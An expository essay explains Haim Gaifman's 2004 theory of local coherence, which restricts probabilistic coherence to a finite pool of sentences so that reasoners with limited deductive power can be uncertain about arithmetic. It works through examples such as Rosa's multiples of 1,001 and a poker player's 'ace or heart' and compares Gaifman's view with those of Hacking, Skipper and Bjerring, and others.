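# Local coherence: Haim Gaifman's probabilities for reasoners with limited deductive power

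## Why ordinary probability leaves no room for doubt about arithmetic

Local coherence is a standard for judging degrees of belief. The logician and philosopher Haim Gaifman proposed it in 2004 for reasoners who can carry out only a limited amount of deduction, which includes every actual reasoner. The usual standard, the mathematical theory of probability, doesn't allow a rational person to be unsure whether a given large number is prime, because arithmetic already determines the answer. Gaifman's standard allows this uncertainty but still sets rules for it.

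The American statistician Leonard Savage, a founder of the theory that treats probabilities as one person's degrees of belief, raised the problem in 1967, before Gaifman offered his answer. Savage described someone who has to risk money on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, this person must compute the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could make allowance for the cost of thinking, "or would that entail paradox?" The philosopher Ian Hacking began an article with this passage and pointed out that the difficulty applies to logical consequence in general, with π as a vivid example.

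Some digits of π are still hard to compute, even with modern hardware. Guinness World Records' *Pi-high computing achievement* (2026) reports a calculation of π to 314 trillion digits, which took one server nearly 110 days of constant work. Someone with ten dollars at stake on a digit well beyond that point would do better to guess than to calculate it. Probability theory rules out giving each possible digit a one in ten chance, although most people would think that sensible.

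### Credences and the rules for them

A credence is a degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1: someone who is 80% confident of rain has credence 0.8 in "it will rain". Write Cr(A) for the credence in a sentence A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) gives the probability axioms in a form that applies directly to sentences:

- No credence is below 0.
- A logical truth, such as "it will rain or it will not rain", has credence 1.
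- If A and B cannot both be true, the credence in "A or B" is Cr(A) + Cr(B). For a fair die, "it lands on 1 or 2" gets 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3.

These axioms require logically equivalent sentences to have equal credences, so "rain and wind" and "wind and rain" can count as one item. Merging equivalent sentences produces a Boolean algebra, a collection that contains the result of applying "and", "or" or "not" to any of its items. The sentence "the coin lands heads" generates an algebra of four items: heads, not heads, the certain "heads or not heads" and the impossible "heads and not heads".

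Credences are coherent if they obey the probability axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives an example of incoherence in which a person has credence 0.75 in A and 0.30 in "not A", which add up to 1.05 instead of 1. If this person pays for bets in proportion to credence, they would pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if A is true, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if A is false. Exactly one ticket will pay, so the person spends $105, gets $100 back and loses $5 whether or not A is true. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and perhaps the most influential argument for the axioms is that a rational person should not be vulnerable to one.

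Coherence concerns credences at one moment. The standard rule for changing them over time is conditionalization. Someone who learns E replaces each Cr(A) with their prior credence in A given E, which is Cr(A and E) divided by Cr(E). For example, someone who learns that a fair die landed on an even number raises their credence in "six" from 1/6 to 1/3.

A proof from axioms is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a rule of inference. The most familiar rule, modus ponens, lets us infer B from A and "if A then B". For example, if we take as given "7 × 13 = 91" and "if 7 × 13 = 91 then 91 is not prime", modus ponens gives "91 is not prime", and the three sentences form a short proof.

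### Logical omniscience

The second axiom gives credence 1 to every logical truth, including those nobody has discovered. Modus ponens also preserves certainty. Suppose Cr(A) = 1 and Cr(if A then B) = 1. B can be false only if A is false or the conditional is false. Both possibilities have credence 0, so "B is false" has credence 0 and B has credence 1. A proof is a chain of such steps, so anyone who is certain of its axioms must be certain of its conclusion, however long the proof is.

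The axioms do handle doubt about premises well. Call 1 − Cr(A) the uncertainty of A. In 1966 the philosopher Patrick Suppes proved that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, three premises with an uncertainty of 1/11 each leave the conclusion with an uncertainty of at most 3/11, and a fourth such premise raises the limit to 4/11. This limit does not depend on the number of steps between premises and conclusion. Yet most doubt about a long argument comes from those steps, because people make mistakes, lose track, or never find them.

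Philosophers call the resulting demand logical omniscience. It requires a reasoner to be certain of every logical truth and to respect every logical consequence, however hard to find. Bayesians, who take credences and these rules as the basis of rational belief, have several replies, which can be tested against the case of Savage's bettor.

Some read the axioms as describing an ideal. On this reading, credences ought to fit together in the same sense that there ought to be no wars, and neither claim tells a particular person what to do now. This may well be the right reading, but the bettor was asking what to do now, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Bayesian epistemology acknowledges that the ideal leaves that practical question open.

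Another reply is to weaken the axioms so that a person may have no credence in some sentences. The bettor can then stay coherent by having no opinion about the digit, but then has no price for the bet. A further version lets credences be intervals and requires only that the interval for a logical truth include 1. If the same rule applies to the digits of π, a bettor who cannot tell whether "the digit is 7" is true needs an interval that includes 1 in case it is true and 0 in case it is false. That interval is the whole range from 0 to 1, which does not help the bettor set a price.

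A few philosophers have gone further and allowed credences below 1 in logical truths. Hacking allowed this for all logical truths in 1967, and Daniel Garber allowed it for some in 1983. Gaifman's proposal belongs to this more radical group.

### Why "n is prime" always gets 0 or 1

"97 is prime" follows from the axioms of arithmetic, the basic rules for addition and multiplication, and not from logic alone. But anyone who can count is presumably certain of those axioms, and once the axioms have credence 1, the argument about modus ponens applies to everything that follows from them.

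Trial division then settles whether any given number is prime. If a number n is a product of two smaller numbers, at least one of them is no larger than the square root of n, since otherwise the product would exceed n. So it is enough to try the divisors from 2 up to the square root. The search for 91 ends at 7, because 91 = 7 × 13, which refutes "91 is prime". The square root of 97 is a little under 10, and no number from 2 to 9 divides 97. It leaves remainder 1 when divided by 2 or 3, remainder 2 when divided by 5, and remainder 6 when divided by 7, and the other candidates are multiples of 2 or 3. Each of these calculations expands into a formal proof from the axioms, and together they prove that 97 is prime.

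The procedure always ends in a proof or a refutation, so for every n, a coherent person who is certain of basic arithmetic has credence 1 in "n is prime" if n is prime and 0 if it is not. For a number of 100 digits, trial division can take close to 10^50 divisions, and a machine that did a billion billion of them each second would need more than 10^24 years. There are far quicker ways to establish that a number is prime, but the zero-one result holds however long the proof takes to find, because it requires only that a proof exists. A finite calculation also settles each digit of π, so credence 1/10 in each possible value is incoherent.

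Gaifman's own early theory has this consequence. He recalled in *Formal Philosophy* (2005) that after graduating he planned a thesis on the foundations of probability while working as a research assistant to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Carnap had been the first to set up a program of assigning probabilities to the sentences of a formal language, but his language had only names for individuals and a few one-place predicates, with no way to say "all" or "some". In *Concerning measures in first order calculi* (1964), Gaifman extended the idea to full first-order languages, which have relations and quantifiers and can express ordinary arithmetic. In that theory, as in the simpler one, whatever can be proved from certain premises is also certain, so a person who gives the axioms of arithmetic credence 1 must give credence 0 or 1 to every claim that a particular number is prime.

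A later version, in Gaifman and Snir's (1982) *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, goes further. It covers languages with a mathematical part and an empirical part, and it gives every purely arithmetical sentence probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, whether or not the axioms suffice to prove it. One of its conditions helps explain why. The probability of "some number has property F" must equal the limit of the probabilities of "0 has F", "0 or 1 has F", "0 or 1 or 2 has F" and so on. If F is "is an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes", a calculation decides whether any given number has F, so each instance gets probability 0 or 1. If no number has F, every probability in the series is 0 and so is the limit. Goldbach's conjecture, which says that no number has F, then has probability 1 even if nobody has proved it.

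Credences of 0 and 1 also prevent learning. If Cr(A) = 0, then Cr(A and E) = 0 for every E, so conditionalization leaves A at 0 forever. Gaifman and Snir call it a kind of dogmatism to give 0 to a hypothesis that could have been true, because no later evidence can change that value. A reasoner can avoid this dogmatism about coin tosses and planets, at least over a wide range of hypotheses, but the ordinary theory requires it about arithmetic. If a mathematician tests a conjecture on a thousand cases and grows more confident, the theory cannot represent the change, since a coherent credence in the conjecture was already 0 or 1 before the testing began.

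### Why possible worlds do not help

Probability theorists usually assign probabilities to events, which are sets of possibilities. On a common philosophical reading, the possibilities are possible worlds, complete ways that things might be, and a proposition is the set of worlds in which it is true. Someone unsure how the thirteenth toss of a coin will land can divide their credence between the worlds where it lands heads and the worlds where it lands tails. A statement of arithmetic doesn't divide the worlds this way. Gaifman and Snir build this into their definition of a world, letting empirical facts vary from one world to the next while keeping pure mathematics fixed. "97 is prime" is true in every world, so it corresponds to the set of all worlds, which has probability 1.

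Worse, "2 + 2 = 4" corresponds to the same set of all possible worlds, as does every other truth of arithmetic, including the true one among the ten sentences about a remote digit of π. If propositions are sets of worlds, there is only one true arithmetical proposition, so nobody can be certain that 2 + 2 = 4 and unsure what the digit is.

One could add impossible worlds, in which 97 is not prime, but this requires a rule for which sentences can be true together in such a world. If any combination is allowed, the rules of probability no longer constrain beliefs about arithmetic. If the worlds must respect the consequences that the reasoner can draw, then sentences and proofs already supply the constraints, and the worlds are redundant.

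Gaifman's 2004 paper therefore assigns probabilities to sentences rather than propositions. "1024 is even" and "2^10 is even" are different sentences, even if they express the same proposition, and a child who has not yet worked out 2^10 may reasonably be surer of the first. Credences then depend on how a number is written, which is a real drawback. But a reasoner with limited powers meets a mathematical fact under some description, and the description affects how hard the fact is to establish.

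Applying probabilities to sentences is not enough to allow doubt about arithmetic. The theories of 1964 and 1982 also did this, but the zero-one result still held because they required all equivalent sentences to have equal probabilities, even when nobody could recognise the equivalence. That requirement must also be relaxed.

### The 2004 proposal

Gaifman's paper, "Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements", came out in May 2004 in an issue of the philosophy journal *Synthese* on the work of Isaac Levi, his colleague at Columbia. Levi, who held that rational people are committed to all the logical consequences of what they accept, replied to every contribution. The paper only sketches a theory. A year later Gaifman still thought that philosophers had "largely underappreciated" the limits on deductive capacity, and that much remained to do, "both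 technically and non-technically". He saw the purpose of formal models of this sort as bringing out basic mechanisms that operate in thinking, and he warned against taking them as realistic pictures of how people reason.

Gaifman proposes requiring coherence only within a finite set of sentences, the pool, which contains the sentences that the reasoner can use in proofs. The reasoner accepts the axioms among them without proof, and perhaps also theorems that other people have established. An implication restricts the reasoner's credences only if the reasoner could write out a proof of it using only sentences from the pool. If the pool contains a complete proof that n is prime, from sentences the reasoner accepts, the reasoner's credence that n is prime must be 1, as in the ordinary theory. If every such proof, and every refutation, needs at least one sentence from outside the pool, the credence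 may lie strictly between 0 and 1, as long as it respects the implications that can be proved within the pool. The bettor can then assign probability 1/10 to a guess about a remote digit of π, provided that calculating the digit requires sentences outside the pool.

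## Three linked sentences: how coherence inside a finite pool works

The calculation that settles a remote digit of π is too long to set out line by line, but a smaller example shows how a pool works. Suppose Rosa has a card on which a friend has written a forty-digit number, N. The friend tells her that N is a multiple of 1,001, and she has credence 0.6 that he is right. She also wonders whether N is a multiple of 7. About one number in seven is, so she gives that a credence of 0.2.

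Rosa knows that 1,001 = 11 × 91 and that 91 = 7 × 13. So she knows that every multiple of 1,001 is a multiple of 91, and that every multiple of 91 is a multiple of 7. But she has never thought about these facts together. If she did, she would see that she should be at least as sure that a number N is a multiple of 7 as that it is a multiple of 1,001.

Three sentences matter here:

- A: N is a multiple of 1,001.
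- B: N is a multiple of 91.
- C: N is a multiple of 7.

Write A → B for "if A then B". Rosa accepts A → B and B → C, and has overlooked A → C.

The ordinary theory rules out both of Rosa's credences. The digits of N are on the card, so arithmetic settles all three sentences, and the theory requires each to have credence 0 or 1. In Gaifman's theory, whether her credences are coherent depends on which sentences are in her pool.

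### Local proofs and the conditions on credences

The accepted axioms are the sentences in a pool that the reasoner may use without proof. They can be axioms of logic, axioms of a subject such as arithmetic, or known theorems. A local proof is an ordinary proof from accepted axioms in which every line belongs to the pool. The reasoner can therefore use modus ponens to derive B from A and A → B only if all three sentences are in the pool.

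It is convenient if the pool contains the negation of each of its sentences. Taken literally, this would make the pool infinite, because A would require "not A", which would require "not not A", and so on. A finite pool can be closed under negation only if we count "not not A" as the same sentence as A.

In the first version of the system, only the sentences in the pool have credences. Gaifman's paper is a sketch, and there is more than one way to write out its rules. One way uses four conditions:

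- (I) Every credence is between 0 and 1, and every sentence with a local proof has credence 1.
- (II) Cr(not A) = 1 − Cr(A).
- (III) If A → B has a local proof, then Cr(A) ≤ Cr(B).
- (IV) If "A or B" is in the pool and there is a local proof that A and B exclude each other, then Cr(A or B) = Cr(A) + Cr(B).

Another condition follows from (III):

- (V) If A → B and B → A both have local proofs, then Cr(A) = Cr(B).

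The reason is that neither credence can be larger than the other.

These are the ordinary rules of probability with "has a proof" weakened to "has a local proof". In the ordinary theory, (III) follows from the other rules. If A implies B, then A and "not B" exclude each other, so the credence in "A or not B" is Cr(A) + 1 − Cr(B). No credence exceeds 1, so Cr(A) can't exceed Cr(B). But this argument uses the sentence "A or not B", which a finite pool may not contain.

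Condition (III) also constrains sentences that are linked only indirectly. Suppose a chain of sentences in the pool leads from one sentence to another, and the implication at each link has a local proof. Credence can't fall at any link, so the last sentence must have at least as much credence as the first, even if the pool contains no sentence that connects the two directly.

If two sentences each lie below the other, they are equivalent within the pool and have the same credence. We can then group equivalent sentences and order the groups in the same way. If there is also a group for every result of applying "and", "or" and "not", the groups form a Boolean algebra, called the local algebra, like the four-item algebra of the coin. A small pool usually gives only a fragment of one, and in the second version Gaifman completes it by giving credences to everything we can build from the pool with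 "and", "or" and "not".

### Rosa's three pools

Let pool 1 contain A, C and A → C, along with their negations. It has no accepted axioms, so nothing has a local proof. Rosa may keep credence 0.6 in A and 0.2 in C. Condition (II) then gives her credence 0.4 in "not A" and 0.8 in "not C", and there are no further constraints.

Under Pool 1, Rosa can have any credence in A → C, such as 0.9. Logicians count A → C as false only if A is true and C is false. On that reading, if her credences are 0.6 in A and 0.2 in C, her credence in A → C must be between 0.4 and 0.6, so 0.9 is too high.

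A bookmaker could exploit this with tickets that each pay $100 if the sentence on them is true. Rosa buys a ticket on A for $60 and a ticket on A → C for $90, and she sells a ticket on C for $20, for a net outlay of $130. If N is a multiple of 7 but not of 1,001, she collects $100 on A → C and pays out $100 on C, so she gets nothing back. In every other case she gets back $100 overall. She therefore loses at least $30 whatever N is.

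Anyone who understands "if" can see this without knowing anything about 91. So the first version lets Rosa make mistakes about the logical words as well as about arithmetic she hasn't worked through. The second version is stricter about the logical words.

Pool 2 adds B, along with A → B and B → C as accepted axioms. An accepted axiom is a one-line proof of itself, so condition (III) now applies twice and gives Cr(A) ≤ Cr(B) ≤ Cr(C). Rosa can no longer assign 0.6 to A and 0.2 to C.

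The conditions don't determine which credence she should change. If she still trusts her friend to degree 0.6 and treats N as otherwise random, the sensible credence in C is about 0.66. This is 0.6 for the multiples of 1,001 plus a seventh of the remaining 0.4, because about one in seven of the other numbers is a multiple of 7. If she is sure for some other reason that 0.2 is right for C, she has to trust her friend less.

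A → C still has no local proof, because to apply modus ponens to A → B, Rosa would need A, which she doesn't accept. Certainty about A → C requires a proof of it, so pool 2 still allows her a credence of 0.9 in that sentence. But her credence in A now can't exceed her credence in C, just as if A → C had been proved. This ordering needs no further line of proof, because her credence in A is no greater than her credence in B, which is no greater than her credence in C.

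In a standard system whose only rule is modus ponens, that proof has seven lines:

1. B → C (accepted)
2. (B → C) → (A → (B → C)) (logical axiom)
3. A → (B → C) (from lines 1 and 2)
4. (A → (B → C)) → ((A → B) → (A → C)) (logical axiom)
5. (A → B) → (A → C) (from lines 3 and 4)
6. A → B (accepted)
7. A → C (from lines 5 and 6)

Line 2 is an instance of the principle that a true statement remains true under any further assumption. Line 4 is an instance of the principle that if A implies "if B then C", and A implies B, then A implies C.

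Pool 3 adds the four missing lines to pool 2, with lines 2 and 4 as accepted axioms. Not counting negations, this increases the pool from six sentences to ten. A → C now has a local proof, so by condition (I) Rosa must have credence 1 in it. If any one of lines 2 to 5 were missing, the proof would fail and her credence could again be below 1.

Local coherence depends on the proof system as well as the pool. If a system had a rule that derives A → C directly from A → B and B → C, it would prove A → C in three lines, all of which are already in pool 2. The choice of system makes little difference to a calculation with millions of steps, which is long in any ordinary system, but it matters more in cases like Rosa's, where we might have hoped for a definite answer about whether a person is being reasonable.

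### Why not limit the number of steps?

A more obvious way to model limited deduction is to limit the length of proofs. Skipper and Bjerring make this precise in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*. Premises n-entail a conclusion if a person can infer it from them in at most n applications of the rules. A person with n = 0 can't reason at all, and people reason better as n increases.

But n-entailment is not transitive. In Skipper and Bjerring's example, the only rule lets you infer either part of an "and" sentence. The sentence "(A and B) and (A and B)" 1-entails "A and B", which 1-entails A. But getting from the first sentence to A takes two steps, so the first does not 1-entail A.

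This prevents us from forming a Boolean algebra. Suppose we also allow the rule that joins two sentences with "and", and we call sentences equivalent if each 1-entails the other. Then A is equivalent to "A and A", which is equivalent to "(A and A) and (A and A)". But A is two steps from the longest sentence, so those two are not equivalent. We therefore can't sort the sentences into groups of equivalents, because "A and A" would have to be in the same group as both of the others, which are not equivalent to each other. Without such groups, we have no Boolean algebra on which to define probabilities.

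One could give up the algebra and require only that credence never fall across a short inference. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, show that this requirement is as strong as one that covers inferences of any length. In a chain of sentences where each obviously implies the next, if credence doesn't fall at any link, it doesn't fall from the first sentence to the last, however unobvious the connection between those two may be.

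In *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, Dogramaci (2018) makes a similar point about belief. A person who always accepted whatever follows from their knowledge by one application of modus ponens would be logically omniscient, yet many people find it plausible that rationality requires at least this much.

Skipper and Bjerring keep the limit on steps but drop the demand that a person's present credences respect short inferences. They use n to describe what the person could come to believe after up to n steps of thought. On their view, someone can be unsure of an easy consequence now and still be logically competent, because a little thinking would make them certain of it.

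Gaifman keeps the demand on present credences but limits the sentences it covers. The argument from chains assumes that every sentence in the chain has a credence. In pool 1, the chain from A to C runs through B, which has no credence, so the argument doesn't apply. It does apply to chains that lie within a pool, so anyone who respects every single step in the pool also respects every chain in it. This is why the ordering of sentences is transitive.

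A pool indirectly limits the length of proofs. A proof never needs to repeat a line, so in a pool of ten sentences no proof needs more than ten lines. Unlike a limit on steps, a pool always allows two local proofs to be joined end to end into another local proof.

Baldi and Hosni (2022), in *A Logic-based Tractable Approximation of Probability*, instead limit how many times a reasoner can split a problem into cases within other cases. They illustrate this with a puzzle by the computer scientist Hector Levesque. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes. If Anne is married, she is looking at George, who is unmarried. If she isn't, Jack, who is married, is looking at her. Baldi and Hosni cite a report that over 80% of people get this wrong, mostly by answering that it cannot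 be determined.

In their system, reasoning at depth 0 uses only information the person already has. The puzzle needs depth 1, because solving it takes one split into cases. At every fixed depth, a computer can check whether a conclusion follows in time that grows only as a power of the problem's size, and at depth 0 implication is transitive. So there are ways to limit reasoning without a pool and without the trouble that step limits cause.

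But the system drops the addition rule for probabilities. Suppose someone knows only that two-thirds of the balls in an urn are yellow or green. At depth 0, her degree of belief in "yellow or green" is 2/3, but her degree of belief in each colour is 0 because she hasn't yet considered them separately.

It also takes no account of length, so a million applications of modus ponens in a row still count as depth 0. That suits Levesque's puzzle, where the difficulty is thinking of the two cases. It suits Rosa less well, since her problem involves no cases, and it offers little to someone who faces a very long calculation. Gaifman's pool can leave out lines that introduce a case as well as lines that merely continue a computation.

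### Overlooking a consequence

Hacking's 1967 system is looser than any of these. It allows someone to be certain of α and of α → β, yet unsure of β, because he has not drawn the inference. In this system, Sam can know that it is Tuesday and that the library is closed on Tuesdays, and still set off to return a book, fairly confident that the library is open.

Hacking's system is based on personal possibility. Something is personally possible for a person who doesn't know it is false. Hacking's versions of the probability rules apply only to the logical connections a person knows about, and he declines to add the assumption that people know the obvious consequences of what they know. Such additions, he wrote, "lead disastrously near the divine sense of knowledge".

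In *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, Pettigrew (2020) defends this approach through the betting argument. A set of bets that loses money in every possible world shows a person to be irrational only if they could foresee the loss. So the worlds that matter are those the person has not yet ruled out by observation, reasoning or any other means.

In Pettigrew's example, a student who has just learned to test formulas with truth tables comes across Peirce's law, ((p → q) → p) → p. The table has four rows, one for each combination of truth values for p and q. The student isn't irrational to have some doubt about the law at first, or to grow more confident as each row comes out true.

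Gaifman can also allow the student's doubt, as long as the pool lacks a proof of Peirce's law. But he objects to Hacking's treatment of someone like Sam. On Gaifman's view, if α and α → β are accepted axioms in the pool, and β is in the pool too, then the three sentences make up a local proof and Sam must be certain of β. If β is not in the pool, Sam has no credence in it.

As a standard of rationality, Gaifman's system has a clear advantage over Hacking's view, because it doesn't excuse every mistake that a person fails to notice. The philosopher Ellery Eells complained in 1985 that on Hacking's view people count as rational so long as they are unaware of any incoherence in their credences. Skipper and Bjerring agree. If nothing limits what can be personally possible, then no mistake is so obvious that a rational person has to notice it. On Hacking's view, Sam could say aloud that it is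 Tuesday and that the library closes on Tuesdays, and still be blameless for expecting it to open.

Gaifman's account describes oversight best when the reasoner has missed an intermediate step in the argument. Most people who get Levesque's puzzle wrong consider the conclusion and remember everything they have been told, but they don't consider the sentence "either Anne is married or she isn't". We can model them with a pool that contains the premises and the conclusion but leaves out this sentence and what follows from it. Their uncertainty is then locally coherent, and we can tell from the model what would remove it.

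The account does less well with Sam. He is walking to the library with a book under his arm, and the natural explanation is that he expects to find it open. This counts against saying that "the library is closed today" is not in his pool and that he therefore has no opinion about it.

A defender of Gaifman might answer that one of the premises is missing instead. Sam has "the library is closed on Tuesdays" in memory, but it isn't among the sentences he can use at the moment. This is plausible as psychology. In a 2026 blog post, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes failing to see a chess move although he knew everything needed to see it. He says that people in this position have the information but haven't turned it into a form they can act on. He argues that explaining such failures requires a model of how people store and retrieve information, which formal revisions of probability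 theory often leave out.

Gaifman's pool contains the sentences a person can use, but it comes with no account of memory to explain why one sentence is available and another is not. If we may drop a sentence from the pool whenever someone overlooks a consequence, every oversight is locally coherent, and Eells's complaint about Hacking applies to Gaifman too. The conditions constrain a person's credences only if we can decide independently what the pool contains, before we look at those credences.

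Treating oversights as gaps raises a further difficulty. Dogramaci discusses an example by the philosopher David Christensen in which Kelly is confident that anyone near a grizzly cub in the wild is in danger, and confident that she is near one, but fails to become confident that she is in danger. If "Kelly is in danger" isn't in her pool, she satisfies all of Gaifman's conditions. Yet Christensen and Dogramaci agree that she is being seriously irrational.

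Dogramaci explains this with an idea from the philosopher Gilbert Harman. People have no duty to draw conclusions that don't interest them, since most would only clutter the mind. But if something interests them, or ought to, and it follows simply from what they know, they are required to believe it. Kelly ought to be interested in whether she is in danger. Gaifman's conditions only restrict credences that a person already has. A rule like Harman's could supplement them by specifying which questions must be in the person's pool.

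Evans, Thompson and Over (2015), in *Uncertain deduction and conditional reasoning*, report an experiment that bears on whether people who haven't put two thoughts together have a gap in their credences or credences that clash. They asked 46 students at a Canadian university to rate how likely statements were. The statements came from 48 conditionals about causes and effects, one of which linked wider use of sun screen to a fall in skin cancer. Half of the students rated the conditionals in one task and the simple statements in another, in random order. The other half saw the statements in groups of three, each laid out as an argument with two premises and a conclusion.

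Evans and his co-authors then checked whether the credence in each conclusion fell in the range that probability theory allows, given the student's credences in the premises. They took the credence in "if p then q" to be the credence in q given p. Suppose a student's credence in "if p then q" is 0.8 and their credence in p is 0.5. Cases where p is true then contribute 0.4 to the credence in q, and cases where p is false contribute anything from 0 to 0.5, so a coherent credence in q is between 0.4 and 0.9.

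Averaged over four kinds of argument, 51% of answers were in range when students rated the statements separately, and 62% when they saw them together. Many of these would be in range by luck, because some ranges are wide. Evans and colleagues subtracted the rate expected from random answers, which left about 2 percentage points for statements rated separately and 9 for statements seen together.

People do better when someone puts the statements together for them, which fits the idea that failing to connect statements is a real source of incoherence. The students who saw the statements separately readily gave numbers for all of them, and those numbers were often inconsistent. This looks more like Hacking's description than Gaifman's, but it is weak evidence against gaps because the students had to give a number for each statement whether or not they already had an opinion.

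Hacking seems to describe people like Sam better. He can say that Sam expects the library to be open and also knows that it is closed on Tuesdays, without first excluding anything from what Sam has in mind. Gaifman can better explain where Sam goes wrong. He also gives a better account of people who are unsure of a conclusion because some step towards it has never occurred to them, as is usual for someone facing a long calculation.

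### Instances too long to write down

Some sentences are missing from a pool because they are too long for anyone to handle. The arithmetic axiom "for all x, x + 0 = x" implies "7 + 0 = 7" and the corresponding sentence for every other number. In the basic notation of formal arithmetic, the name of a number n is the symbol 0 with n copies of a "successor" symbol in front of it. The name of 7 therefore has eight symbols, and the sentence for 10^100 has more symbols than there are atoms in the observable universe.

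Gaifman allows an agent to accept "for all x, α(x)" and leave an instance out of the pool if it is too long to handle. The agent then has no credence in that instance but is still coherent. In the ordinary theory, someone certain of the general axiom must also be certain of each of its infinitely many instances, including those that nobody could write or read.

The same applies to general claims the agent is not certain of. Suppose someone has credence 0.9 that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If the pool contains the instance for 1,000 and the logical axiom linking the general claim to it, condition (III) requires a credence of at least 0.9 in that instance. But it imposes no such requirement for numbers the pool leaves out. Gaifman and Snir's limit condition from 1982 has no counterpart here, because a finite pool contains only finitely many instances.

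Leaving out instances can also hide a contradiction. Elga and Rayo discuss the logician Gottlob Frege, whose axioms for the foundations of mathematics turned out to be inconsistent. In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him and pointed out a plainly contradictory instance of one axiom, Basic Law V. In the ordinary theory nobody can coherently be certain of all of Frege's axioms, because credence 1 in them would require credence 1 in a contradiction, which must have credence 0. But if Frege's pool contained the general law and not that instance, he could be certain of his axioms and still satisfy Gaifman's conditions.

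The first version is so weak that credences can satisfy it even when the pool contains part of the derivation of a contradiction. Let R be the set of all sets that are not members of themselves, and let D be the sentence "R is a member of R". Frege's axioms imply that D is true if it is false, and false if it is true. Suppose that a pool contains D, "not D" and the two implications between them, with the implications as accepted axioms, but none of the further logical steps. Condition (V) makes D and "not D" equally credible, and condition (II) makes their credences add up to 1, so D gets a credence of exactly 0.5 even though it has no consistent truth value. The conditions become impossible to satisfy only when the pool contains enough steps to derive an outright contradiction.

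### The assumption that the agent finds every local proof

Condition (I) assigns credence 1 to every sentence with a local proof, whether or not the agent has noticed the proof. Gaifman admits this is an idealization. He replaces a reasoner who knows every consequence of the axioms with one who knows every consequence provable within the pool.

For a computer this is a modest assumption. If modus ponens is the only rule, the computer can start by marking the accepted axioms. It then looks for marked sentences A and A → B where B is in the pool but unmarked, marks B, and repeats until it finds no more. In pool 3 the accepted axioms are lines 1, 2, 4 and 6, and the computer then marks lines 3, 5 and 7, in that order. Each step marks a new sentence, so a pool of a million sentences takes at most a million steps.

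No person could do this reliably for a million sentences. The size of the pool may not be the real issue, even if a person's pool is much smaller than that. Skipper and Bjerring raise a similar objection to Garber's 1983 system, which also restricts the sentences a person considers. They argue that people fall short of omniscience because they have limited resources for reasoning in whatever language they use, not because their language is restricted.

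They also repeat a complaint by Eells that applies to Garber more than to Gaifman's first version. Garber closes his language under "and", "or" and "not", so it contains logical truths too complicated for anyone to recognise, and his system requires certainty about all of them. Gaifman's pool needs to contain only the sentences the modeller chooses. If a complicated truth is in the pool but its proof isn't, the first version doesn't require certainty about it.

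The objection about limited resources is harder to answer, and the experiment by Evans and his co-authors supports it. Even with both premises and the conclusion in view, the students' credences fell in the permitted range only 62% of the time. For arguments of the form "if p then q; not q; therefore not p", they did worse than chance. They also had trouble with plain negation. Their average credence was 0.52 in positive statements such as "more people will use sun screen" and 0.39 in the negations, which adds up to 0.91 instead of 1.

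Those students were violating condition (II), which involves only a sentence and its negation and requires no proof. Someone who misses a thousand-line proof can still be coherent within a smaller pool that leaves out some of the lines. But if someone's credences in a sentence and its negation don't add up to 1, they can be coherent only within a pool that leaves out one of the two sentences they have just rated.

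## An ace or a heart: what the stronger version demands

People who handle "not" correctly can still make mistakes with "or". Elga and Rayo report an example from Dogramaci about a poker player waiting for a card from a shuffled deck. Her credence is 4/52 that it will be an ace, 13/52 that it will be a heart, and 1/52 that it will be both. What should her credence be that it will be an ace or a heart?

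The probability of drawing an ace or a heart is 16/52, since there are four aces and thirteen hearts, and the ace of hearts is both. Working this out takes a moment, and Elga and Rayo think that by many everyday standards a player who hasn't done so may reasonably have some other credence, though they don't say which. A player who forgot the overlap would arrive at 17/52. Suppose instead that the player hasn't counted at all, has a vague sense that aces and hearts make up a good part of the deck, and settles on 30/52.

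### What the first version permits

A stands for "the card is an ace" and H for "the card is a heart". The pool contains A, H, "A or H" and their negations, with "if A then (A or H)" and "if H then (A or H)" as accepted axioms. Her credence in "A or H" then can't be lower than her credence in H, which is 13/52. The addition rule covers only sentences that exclude each other, and A and H don't, so the conditions set no upper limit and 30/52 is locally coherent.

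It is too high whatever she thinks about the ace of hearts. Suppose she buys a ticket for $30 that pays $52 if the card is an ace or a heart. She also sells a ticket on an ace for $4 and one on a heart for $13, each with the same $52 prize. She is $13 down before the deal. If the card is neither an ace nor a heart, no ticket pays. If it is an ace or a heart but not both, she collects $52 and pays out $52. If it is the ace of hearts, she collects $52 and pays out $104, so she loses at least $13 whatever the card is.

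Adding "A and H" to the pool, with credence 1/52, doesn't fix this, because she also needs "A and not H" to derive 16/52 from the conditions. An ace is either the ace of hearts or some other ace, so "A and not H" gets 4/52 − 1/52 = 3/52. A card that is an ace or a heart is either a heart or an ace of another suit, and these exclude each other, so "A or H" gets 13/52 + 3/52 = 16/52. The pool must contain every sentence in this argument, along with proofs of the equivalences and exclusions, so in effect the first version requires the right answer only from someone who already has the whole argument.

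### The second version

Gaifman sketches the rules of his second version in a footnote, and there is again more than one way to write them out.

We start with the pool and add every sentence that can be built from its sentences with "and", "or" and "not". We then put two sentences in the same group if local proofs show that each implies the other, and put every sentence with a local proof in the group of "A or not A". We merge groups further only where the laws of Boolean algebra require it. For example, "A and H" must be in the same group as "H and A", and replacing part of a sentence with an equivalent must give an equivalent sentence. The result is the smallest equivalence that respects the local proofs and yields a Boolean algebra. The ordinary rules of probability then apply to the groups.

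The poker player now has a credence in "A and H" as soon as she has credences in A and H, and the four possible cases must add up:

| Case | Credence |
|---|---|
| ace of hearts | 1/52 |
| another ace | 3/52 |
| another heart | 12/52 |
| neither | 36/52 |

The first three cases make up "A or H", so her credence in it must be 16/52. Even if she had no settled view about the ace of hearts, that credence would have to lie between 13/52 and 17/52. The second version therefore rules out a credence of 30/52.

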